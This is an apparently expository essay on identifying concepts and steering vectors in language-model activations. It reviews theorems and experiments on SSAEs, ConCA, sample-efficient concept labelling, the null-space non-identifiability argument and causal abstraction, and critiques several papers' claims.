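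In synthetic tests, training found the right axes anyway. With two or three normally distributed concepts and three kinds of mixing, MCCs ranged from 0.89 to 0.99, compared with 0.60 to 0.86 for two versions without the constraint. A separate score showed that an ordinary autoencoder's code also contained all the information about them, so the improvement came from separating the concepts.

For tests on text, the researchers used biographies with simulated salary answers. To study refusal, they used prompts that were harmful, harmless or only seemingly harmful. The largest of their three language models was Llama-3.1-8B. In the refusal study, they formed three classes and learned two concepts, the most that three classes allow. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) also relies on differences between classes, such as species of animal, and proves that sufficiently diverse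 classes can identify concepts without a specific parametric model.

Joshi and colleagues write that the method of Goyal and colleagues "cannot extract steering vectors". The two papers share an author, Dhanya Sridhar. The method can't extract them because its encoder reduces an activation with thousands of dimensions to a few concept values. If the encoder is linear, its rows are reading directions, which leave most of each steering vector undetermined, as in the context theorem of Rajendran and colleagues. An SSAE avoids this because its decoder has to reconstruct the whole activation difference. The method of Goyal and colleagues has no such decoder and is designed to discard whatever doesn't affect the behaviour. If the encoder is nonlinear, a suitable steering vector may also depend on the starting activation.

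The published abstract describes the concepts as "latent directions in LM activations", but the theorem supports this only for reading concepts from activations, not for steering. An analyst could still derive candidate steering vectors, either by taking the shortest vector that changes one learned concept value and leaves the others unchanged, or by averaging the activation differences between pairs of texts whose codes differ in only one concept. Neither method is guaranteed to steer the intended concept.

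### A few labels

Identifiability theorems assume unlimited data, so they don't show how many examples are enough. In the earlier example, a rotation made two Gaussian concepts unidentifiable until a second collection changed the variance of "French". The concepts are identifiable whether that variance rises from 1 to 4 or only to 1.02, but the smaller change takes far more data to detect. If the variance rises to 4, the wrong coordinates have a covariance of −1.5, and about 25 texts are enough to distinguish this from zero by three standard errors. If it rises only to 1.02, the covariance is −0.01 and the same test takes about 90,000 texts.

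*Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* gives an explicit sample size for finding which learned variable corresponds to which human concept. It assumes that causal representation learning has already recovered $d$ variables $m_1, \dots, m_d$ perfectly, up to order and a separate transformation of each. An annotator then labels $n$ examples with the values of $d$ human concepts.

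The method describes each variable with $p$ features, $\varphi(m_j)$, such as the variable itself or several curves computed from it. For each concept, it predicts the label $y$ from the features of all variables by minimising

$$\frac1n\sum_{\ell=1}^n\Big(y^{(\ell)} - \sum_{j=1}^d \varphi(m_j^{(\ell)})^\top\beta_j\Big)^2 + \lambda\sqrt p\,\sum_{j=1}^d\|\beta_j\| .$$

This is the Group Lasso, a regression whose penalty tends to set all of an irrelevant variable's coefficients to zero together. The variable with the longest $\beta_j$ is the candidate match, and a final step ensures that no two concepts share a variable.

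Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the label noise and $E$ the largest acceptable error in any $\beta_j$. With a suitable $\lambda$, the method reaches this accuracy for all concepts with probability at least $1-\eta$ if

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{64\,\kappa^2\sigma^2}{E^2}\left(p + \sqrt{8p\log\frac d\eta} + 8\log\frac d\eta\right) .$$

To guarantee the correct matches, $E$ must be at most half the length of the true coefficients. $\kappa$ depends on how correlated the variables are. The features must have correlations below $1/(14a)$ for some $a > 1$, with a stricter limit when $p$ is larger, and then $\kappa = 1 + 24/(7(a-1))$.

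This example has one feature per variable, a true coefficient of 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and $\eta = 0.05$. For ten nearly uncorrelated variables, the bound is about 3,200 labels. For 1,000 variables it is only about 5,700, because $d$ appears inside a logarithm. Correlation has a much larger effect. Allowing correlations of up to 0.036 raises the bound for ten variables to about 63,000, and above roughly 0.07 the theorem doesn't apply. The correlation between French and formality could easily exceed that limit.

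Far fewer labels were enough in the experiments, provided the first stage had worked well. On synthetic data with ten causal variables, a linear version of the method matched all ten correctly with 20 labels when it used variables from a model designed for such data. When it used variables from an iVAE, it mismatched 41% with 20 labels, 20% with 100 and 2% with 1,000.

Even with 10,000 labels and no mismatches, the iVAE variables predicted the true ones with an average $R^2$ of only 0.28, compared with 0.77 for the better model. Labels can therefore be enough to pick out the best available variable even when that variable is a poor match for the true one. The method assumes perfect recovery in its first stage, so a bound for the whole procedure would also have to cover errors there. The experiments used synthetic data and computer-generated images, not language models.

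### Unmixing log posteriors

Matching would be easier if the theory specified what each coordinate measures. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, propose a method, ConCA, whose coordinates should be log probabilities of concept values. It builds on the formula that Liu and colleagues derived for the last-layer activation, but replaces the combinations of concept values with a separate term for each value $v$ of each concept $i$:

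$$h(x) \approx \sum_i\sum_v a_{iv}\log p(c_i = v \mid x) + b .$$

The theorem removes the combinations by assuming that the text almost completely determines every concept. This excludes common cases, such as "The ruler of a kingdom is a", where the text does not determine the ruler's gender. The other conditions resemble those of the earlier theorem.

Even if the formula holds, the log posteriors remain mixed. The ConCA paper acknowledges that many solutions produce the same activations, and adds a sparsity penalty to choose among them. It cites theorems from dictionary learning for uniqueness.

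Those theorems don't transfer directly, because they require a code with many zeros. A log probability is zero only when the model is certain of a value, and strongly negative when the value is unlikely, so the true code is mostly nonzero. ConCA therefore applies its penalty after an approximately exponential function has turned the code back into something like probabilities. But the probabilities for each concept's values add up to 1, so their total over all concepts is the same for every text, and a penalty on that total is no lower for texts that involve few concepts. A uniqueness proof for ConCA would have to deal with both the mostly nonzero code and the constant total.

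To evaluate the method, the researchers trained classifiers on the 27 sets of word pairs from Park and colleagues and correlated their outputs with the learned coordinates. The average correlation was about 0.70 to 0.80 for the best ConCA variant and 0.60 to 0.70 for three kinds of SAE. The models were three sizes of Pythia (up to 2.8 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (1 billion) and Qwen3 (1.7 billion).

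Sparsity probably does not explain this advantage. On Pythia-70M, the researchers varied the strength of the sparsity penalty from 0.00005 to 0.1, and for most variants the correlation stayed between about 0.72 and 0.74. If the penalty were what identified the right coordinates, weakening it by a factor of 2,000 should change the correlation. The variants also normalise the code and omit the SAE's usual activation function, which may matter more.

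ConCA's practical advantage is less clear. The researchers trained classifiers on its coordinates using 4 to 128 labelled examples from each of 113 datasets. ConCA often did better than the SAEs, but the differences were not statistically significant. It did better than the SAEs in nearly all settings on eight datasets where the test examples differed systematically from the training examples.

### The routes compared

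The grades in this table are those that the theory promises with unlimited data, whatever the experiments achieved.

| Route | Required data | Key assumption | Grade of identifiability | Largest language model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contexts: Rajendran and colleagues | A base dataset and $n+1$ filtered ones for $n$ concepts | Gaussian filters on varied sets of concepts | Permutation-scaling, plus a constant, for concept values | LLaMA-7B, with a simpler method |
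| Paired differences: Joshi and colleagues | Pairs of texts with unknown changes | Linear activations; each concept sometimes changes without any given other one | Permutation-scaling, for steering vectors | Llama-3.1-8B; main results on Gemma-2-2B |
| Time order: Song and colleagues | Activations in their original order | Linear, sparse effects between concepts | Permutation-scaling claimed, but the conditions can't all hold with one lag | Pythia-160M; reduced versions on Gemma-2-2B |
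| Behaviour: Goyal and colleagues | Texts sorted by the model's behaviour | Each concept alone separates some pair of classes | Permutation-scaling claimed, for concept values | Llama-3.1-8B |
| A few labels: *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* | Recovered variables and some labelled examples | Perfect recovery beforehand; weak correlations | Matches already identified variables to named concepts | None |
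| Log posteriors: Liu and colleagues | Activations from ordinary text | The text almost determines every concept | No uniqueness theorem of its own | Pythia-2.8B |

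## When different steering vectors produce the same behaviour

The positive theorems start from data about concepts, such as filtered collections or pairs of texts, whereas engineers usually judge a steering vector by whether it changes what the model writes. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that this test can never single out one vector, because infinitely many others would change the output in the same way. Joshi and colleagues' result that SSAEs identify steering vectors concerns different data, so the two results need not conflict. The proof of non-identifiability also covers less than the paper's title suggests.

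### The null-space argument

Let $F$ be the part of the model after the steered layer. It turns an activation into logits, the scores from which the model computes next-token probabilities. Venkatesh and Kurapath call two steering vectors $v$ and $v'$ observationally equivalent if

$$F(h(x) + \alpha v) = F(h(x) + \alpha v') \quad\text{for every prompt } x \text{ and strength } \alpha .$$

They treat a vector and its multiples as one direction. Since $F$ consists of many nonlinear layers, they replace it with a linear approximation around the unsteered activation:

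$$F(h(x) + \alpha v) \approx F(h(x)) + \alpha J(x)\, v .$$

The Jacobian $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the entries of the activation. Its null space contains the vectors $v_0$ with $J(x)v_0 = 0$. For any such vector and any number $\beta$,

$$J(x)(v + \beta v_0) = J(x)v ,$$

so $v$ and $v + \beta v_0$ have the same effect on the approximate output. The paper illustrates this with activations in three dimensions and two outputs that depend only on the first two. Steering with $(1, 0, 0)$ or $(1, 0, 7)$ then gives the same result. A single nonzero null vector is enough to produce infinitely many equivalent steering vectors, most of which point in different directions.

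### Every prompt and every strength

The definition requires equal outputs for all prompts and strengths, but the proof uses the Jacobian at one prompt and a linear approximation that is reliable only for small $\alpha$. Two small examples that are not from the paper show what can go wrong.

Suppose the output is the first coordinate of a two-dimensional activation for one prompt and the second coordinate for another. Each Jacobian has nonzero vectors in its null space, but the two null spaces share only the zero vector, so the two prompts together determine $v$. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that only the intersection of the null spaces matters. They reply that more prompts don't help if all the Jacobians share a null space, but their proof does not establish that the Jacobians share one.

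Now let the output be $h_1 + \max(0, h_2 - 1)$ and start from the activation $(0, 0)$. The derivative with respect to $h_2$ is zero there, so $(0, 1)$ is a null vector, and $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ are equivalent in the linear approximation. These two steering vectors give the same output up to a strength of 1, but at a strength of 3, $(1, 0)$ gives 3 and $(1, 1)$ gives 5.

The Jacobian may not have a null space. With about 50,000 tokens and 4,000 activation dimensions, it has far more rows than columns, and the paper notes that its rank can equal the number of columns. The paper then uses the "effective rank", which counts only singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches different directions) above a threshold such as 1/10,000 of the largest. Directions below the threshold still have a small effect on the output. The architecture also makes singular values of exactly zero unlikely.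 Each layer adds an update to the residual stream, so the layer's derivative at a given token is the identity matrix plus the derivative of the update. The layer can remove a direction only if the update's derivative exactly cancels the identity along that direction.

At the last layer, a fixed matrix of output vectors maps activations to logits. Adding a constant to every logit does not change the softmax probabilities, so a direction has no effect on them only if it is orthogonal to all differences between output vectors. The diversity condition of Roeder and colleagues rules out such directions, so when it holds, adding different vectors to the matrix's input always gives different probabilities for at least one token. Many models rescale the activation before this step, so changing only its length does not affect the probabilities, but the direction of that change is the activation's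 own and varies from text to text.

Some models have steering vectors that are exactly equivalent. In GPT-2 and Pythia, every component that reads the residual stream first applies layer normalisation. Adding the same number to every entry changes only the mean, which layer normalisation subtracts, so adding the vector $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ has no effect at any layer, for any prompt or at any strength. Llama and Qwen models use a normalisation that does not subtract the mean, so they lack this symmetry. The symmetry covers only one direction among thousands, so it gives a much smaller family of equivalent vectors than the paper describes.

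A large family of steering vectors can pass the same finite test of behaviour. Scoring one trait on 100 prompts gives 100 numbers. In the linear approximation, each score gives one linear equation for $v$, which has 4,096 unknown entries in Llama-3.1-8B. At least 3,996 dimensions therefore remain free, even if the Jacobian has full rank at every prompt. Vectors that pass the test could still have different effects on other prompts, on other traits or at greater strengths.

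### The perturbation experiments

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested for equivalence at the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They steered for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed $v$ as the mean difference over 50 pairs of prompts and drew random unit vectors $v_\perp$ orthogonal to $v$. They then steered separately with $v$ and $v + v_\perp$ on 100 new prompts, and classifiers scored how strongly each output showed the trait. The researchers compared the scores using Cohen's $d$, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, and counted absolute values below 0.2 as negligible.

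With ten random vectors per trait, the average was 0.119 on Llama and 0.131 on Qwen. Two independent samples of 100 scores with no true difference would average about 0.11, so the perturbation had hardly any detectable effect on the mean score. With 50 random vectors per trait, the averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.29. Three of the ten averages exceeded the threshold, those for sentiment on both models and politeness on Llama.

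However, a random orthogonal vector lies mostly outside the null space, which by the paper's own estimate contains only 20–25% of the vector's squared length. The rest affects the logits but does not consistently favour the trait. We would therefore expect the same result even if every concept had a unique steering vector. A random vector is nearly orthogonal to the reading direction for truthfulness, so adding it hardly changes truthfulness, whatever it does to other concepts. The size of the perturbation also matters. If $v$ has length 10, adding a vector of length 1 turns it by less than 6 degrees.

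*On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the work, scored formality, politeness and humour with lexical rules. Its abstract states that orthogonal perturbations achieve 95–100% of the original steering effect. A results column labelled "Perp-Only", with values from 95.6% to 101.5%, seems to compare steering with $v_\perp$ alone to steering with $v$. If so, a random vector worked about as well as the steering vector. The null-space argument can't explain this, because a null vector has no effect on its own. More likely, steering barely changed the scores, in which case the unsteered model would also have reached nearly 100% on this measure.

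The comparison of extraction methods raises the same doubt. Venkatesh and Kurapath compared the mean difference with the first principal component of the activations. For sentiment on Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, yet their scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. They call this the most striking case of equivalence. But the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and in the linear regime reversing it reverses the effect. Unless they chose the sign by its effect on sentiment, two strong effects would have matched only by luck, whereas two weak effects would be similar with either sign.

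The earlier version also compared logits directly, which avoids the problem of insensitive scores. It reports the ratio

$$R = \frac{\|\ell(v) - \ell(v + v_\perp)\|}{\|\ell(v) - \ell(v_{\text{rand}})\|} ,$$

where $\ell(\cdot)$ contains the next-token logits after steering with a given vector and $v_{\text{rand}}$ is a random vector of the same length as $v$. In this test, $v_\perp$ had that length as well. All six ratios were below 1, between 0.49 and 0.90, and the paper takes this as support for equivalence. But the numerator measures only the effect of adding a random vector, while the denominator measures the effect of adding one and removing $v$. In the linear approximation the two effects in the denominator are typically unrelated, so

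$$R \approx \frac{\|Jv_\perp\|}{\sqrt{\|Jv\|^2 + \|Jv_{\text{rand}}\|^2}} ,$$

which is below 1 even if there is no null space. If random vectors change the logits exactly as much as $v$ does, the ratio is $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$, and the six reported ratios average 0.70. The perturbation therefore changed the logits about as much as steering did. The most likely next token also differed in 4% to 19% of cases, which is incompatible with equivalence as the paper defines it.

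The earlier version tested equivalence on other kinds of prompts, including medical and legal topics, emails, tweets and ethical dilemmas. Cohen's $d$ ranged from 0.21 to 0.63 across 24 combinations of model, trait and prompt type, so every value exceeded the threshold of 0.2. The paper nevertheless concludes that the vectors remain largely equivalent.

The current version estimates the null space from the covariance matrix of activations instead of the Jacobian. The covariance matrix shows how much activations vary in each direction, not which directions later layers ignore. When computed from 100 activations, it has a rank of at most 99, so it would suggest thousands of null directions in any wide model. Steering in a direction where natural activations never vary could still change the output considerably. A direct test would compute Jacobians at many prompts, look for a direction that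 they all map nearly to zero, and add a large multiple of it to a steering vector that has a clear effect.

### Assumptions meant to restore identifiability

The earlier version lists four structural assumptions and claims that they identify steering vectors up to order and scale.

- Statistical independence: the activation is a linear mixture of independent concepts, of which at most one is Gaussian.
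- Sparsity: the steering vector has few nonzero entries, and the Jacobian satisfies the restricted isometry property for sparse vectors.
- Multiple environments: the distribution of prompts varies, while the effect of the concept on the output stays the same.
- Cross-layer consistency: the steering vectors at successive layers map onto one another, apart from small errors.

Assuming that concepts are independent leads to linear ICA, whose guarantee is sound but does not cover correlated concepts such as French and formality. The sparsity assumption differs from that of Joshi and colleagues, whose SSAE assumes that few concepts change in each pair but allows every steering vector to be dense. Here the vector itself must have few nonzero entries, and whether it does depends on the coordinates of the activation space. The paper warns that Jacobians do not generally satisfy the isometry property.

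For multiple environments, the proof concedes that the method recovers concepts only up to an invertible transformation, which can still mix them. Cross-layer consistency can't remove exact null vectors at all. If $D_\ell$ is the derivative of layer $\ell$, the chain rule gives

$$J_\ell = J_{\ell+1} D_\ell ,$$

so $J_\ell v_0 = 0$ implies $J_{\ell+1}(D_\ell v_0) = 0$. A direction that does not affect the output therefore becomes another such direction at the next layer, or disappears. The paper claims that null vectors generally leave the null space as they pass through the layers. That would require the vector to pass through something other than the layer's own derivative.

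### Concept data and behavioural data

This does not contradict the positive theorems, because they assume that the analyst observes more than outputs. Suppose that switching a text from English to French changes its activation by $a = (1, 0, 0)$ and that later layers ignore the third coordinate. Steering with $(1, 0, 5)$ then gives the same output as steering with $a$. But an SSAE is trained to reconstruct activation differences. If it used $(1, 0, 5)$ as its decoder column for French, it would reconstruct the difference between the activations of an English text and its translation with a squared error of 25, so training would rule out that column.

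Venkatesh and Kurapath describe their setting as "white-box", meaning that the researcher can observe activations at the steered layer, but their formula for equivalence compares only outputs. If it also compared the steered activations, any two different vectors would be trivially distinguishable, since the activations would differ by $\alpha(v - v')$. This difference would not show which vector corresponds to the concept. To determine that, the researcher needs data in which the concept varies.

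The context theorem of Rajendran and colleagues also relies on concept data, but it leaves much of each steering vector undetermined because filtered data don't constrain some of its components. The null-space argument leads to a similar conclusion because outputs don't respond to some components of the vector.

Identifying a concept's direction from data does not show whether the model uses that direction, which only interventions on the model can show. In the same example, if translation into French changes the activation by $(1, 0, 5)$ instead, an SSAE should recover $(1, 0, 5)$. This vector correctly describes how activations change with language, but adding its last component does nothing because later layers do not use it. A model could even represent a concept linearly in coordinates that later layers ignore completely, in which case the concept would be identifiable but its steering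 vector would have no effect.

### Causes in the text and causes in the network

In causal representation learning, "causal" refers to the process that produced the data. Rajendran and colleagues do not claim to recover that process, and they use conditional rather than interventional data.

A two-variable example shows what conditional data leave open. Let French and formality be Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5. In one model of how the texts arose, writing in French makes authors more formal:

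$$c_{\text{formal}} = 0.5\, c_{\text{French}} + \epsilon .$$

In another, formal occasions lead authors to choose French:

$$c_{\text{French}} = 0.5\, c_{\text{formal}} + \epsilon' .$$

With suitable noise, both models give the same joint distribution. A filter multiplies that distribution by the same factor in both models, so every filtered dataset also has the same distribution under both. Texts selected for a French value very close to 2 have an average formality of about 1 under either model. But if someone made authors write with a French value of 2, average formality would rise to 1 under the first model and stay at 0 under the second. Filtered datasets therefore can't be used to tell which model is right, however many there are, even though Theorem 1 could identify both concepts.

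Adding the steering vector for French raises the value of French in the activation and leaves the value of formality unchanged, so it corresponds to neither kind of selection. An intervention in the usual sense fixes one variable and then recomputes everything that depends on it. Under the first model, raising French by one unit should therefore also raise formality by 0.5, and the matching vector is $a_{\text{French}} + 0.5\,a_{\text{formal}}$. A method based on time order may recover this kind of vector. The vector $a_{\text{French}}$ alone corresponds to changing French while holding formality fixed, which statisticians call a controlled direct effect.

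Engineers often want this kind of control, for example to translate a casual message without making it formal. But it means they can't use the identified vector to predict what would happen if someone changed the concept in the world and let the consequences follow. They also can't construct the other vector from the identified directions alone, because its coefficient of 0.5 is a causal effect that filtered data do not determine.

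The network is a second causal system, and it is easier to experiment on. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which describes activation steering and many other interpretability methods in one mathematical framework, notes that researchers can measure and change a neural network's variables with perfect precision, which they can't do with brains or economies. A change at layer 10 spreads through all the later layers. If layer 15 computes formality partly from French, adding $a_{\text{French}}$ at layer 10 also changes formality, while adding the corresponding vector at layer 20 may not. Whether steering one concept leaves another unchanged can therefore depend on the layer, and the relations between concepts inside the network need not match those in the world.

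### How many explanations fit the same network

Experiments on the network can establish what a vector does, but it is harder to establish that the vector acts on a variable called "French" in the model's computation. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to describe a network's computation as a simpler algorithm, has its own identifiability problem. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in networks small enough for every candidate explanation to be enumerated. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

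A network could compute XOR in several ways, such as by combining "A or B" with "not both", or "A but not B" with "B but not A". To find out which algorithm a network uses, researchers apply interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, save some internal values, insert them while it processes another input, and check whether the output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same swap. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of interventions for which the outputs match.

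Méloux and colleagues found that several algorithms fitted the same network perfectly, and that the same algorithm fitted perfectly in several places in the network. They also found many subnetworks that could compute XOR on their own, each with more than one consistent interpretation. Finding one algorithm in several places is the closest parallel to finding several steering vectors for one concept. It is also more troubling than the perturbation experiments, because the candidates passed an exact test instead of getting similar average scores. However, XOR has only four possible inputs, so the test can rule out few candidates. Language models can be tested in far more varied ways, but they also have far more candidate explanations.

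Larger networks have a further problem, because researchers rarely assume that a variable has its own neurons. They apply an invertible map to the activation and look for the variable in the transformed coordinates. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this map can be arbitrarily nonlinear, any network can match any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, mainly that different inputs produce different activations and that the activations at each layer can produce every output.

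If an activation still contains all the information about the input, a sufficiently flexible map can compute the algorithm's intermediate value from it and place that value in its own coordinate. After the interchange, the inverse map can return an activation from which the network produces the required output. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this on a task where a model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. With nonlinear maps, even randomly initialised language models reached an interchange accuracy of 100%. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score, so the complexity of the map may provide information that the score alone does not.

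Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this trivial result. The linear assumption therefore matters for both causal explanations and the identifiability theorems, but its usefulness is not evidence that it is true. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) makes the narrower claim that nobody had yet found a nonlinear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. Both can be right, because a network may encode information in a form that its later layers never use. The same paper also reports a debate in neuroscience about whether arbitrary linear maps are too permissive or too restrictive.

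Uniqueness may not always be necessary. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic standard under which an explanation only has to help someone predict or control behaviour. By that standard, an engineer who wants French output can use any vector that produces it without unacceptable side effects. Successful steering is not enough, however, to show that a model represents honesty in one particular direction. Méloux and colleagues also discuss stricter criteria and validating an explanation with several complementary tests. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) observes that causal abstraction only classifies an interpretation as valid or invalid, although some interpretations capture a model's behaviour better than others or explain only part of it.

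For an identified concept, an interchange intervention would be a stronger test than adding a vector at an arbitrary strength. Given activations $z$ and $z'$ of two texts, it replaces the value of concept $k$ in the first with its value in the second:

$$z + a_k\, r_k^\top (z' - z) ,$$

where $r_k$ is the reading direction and $a_k$ the steering vector. For pairs like those in its training data, an SSAE provides both parts, and the unknown sign and scale cancel when the two are multiplied. For an English text and a French one that is also more formal, a researcher could transfer only the French component and check whether the model switches language but stays casual.
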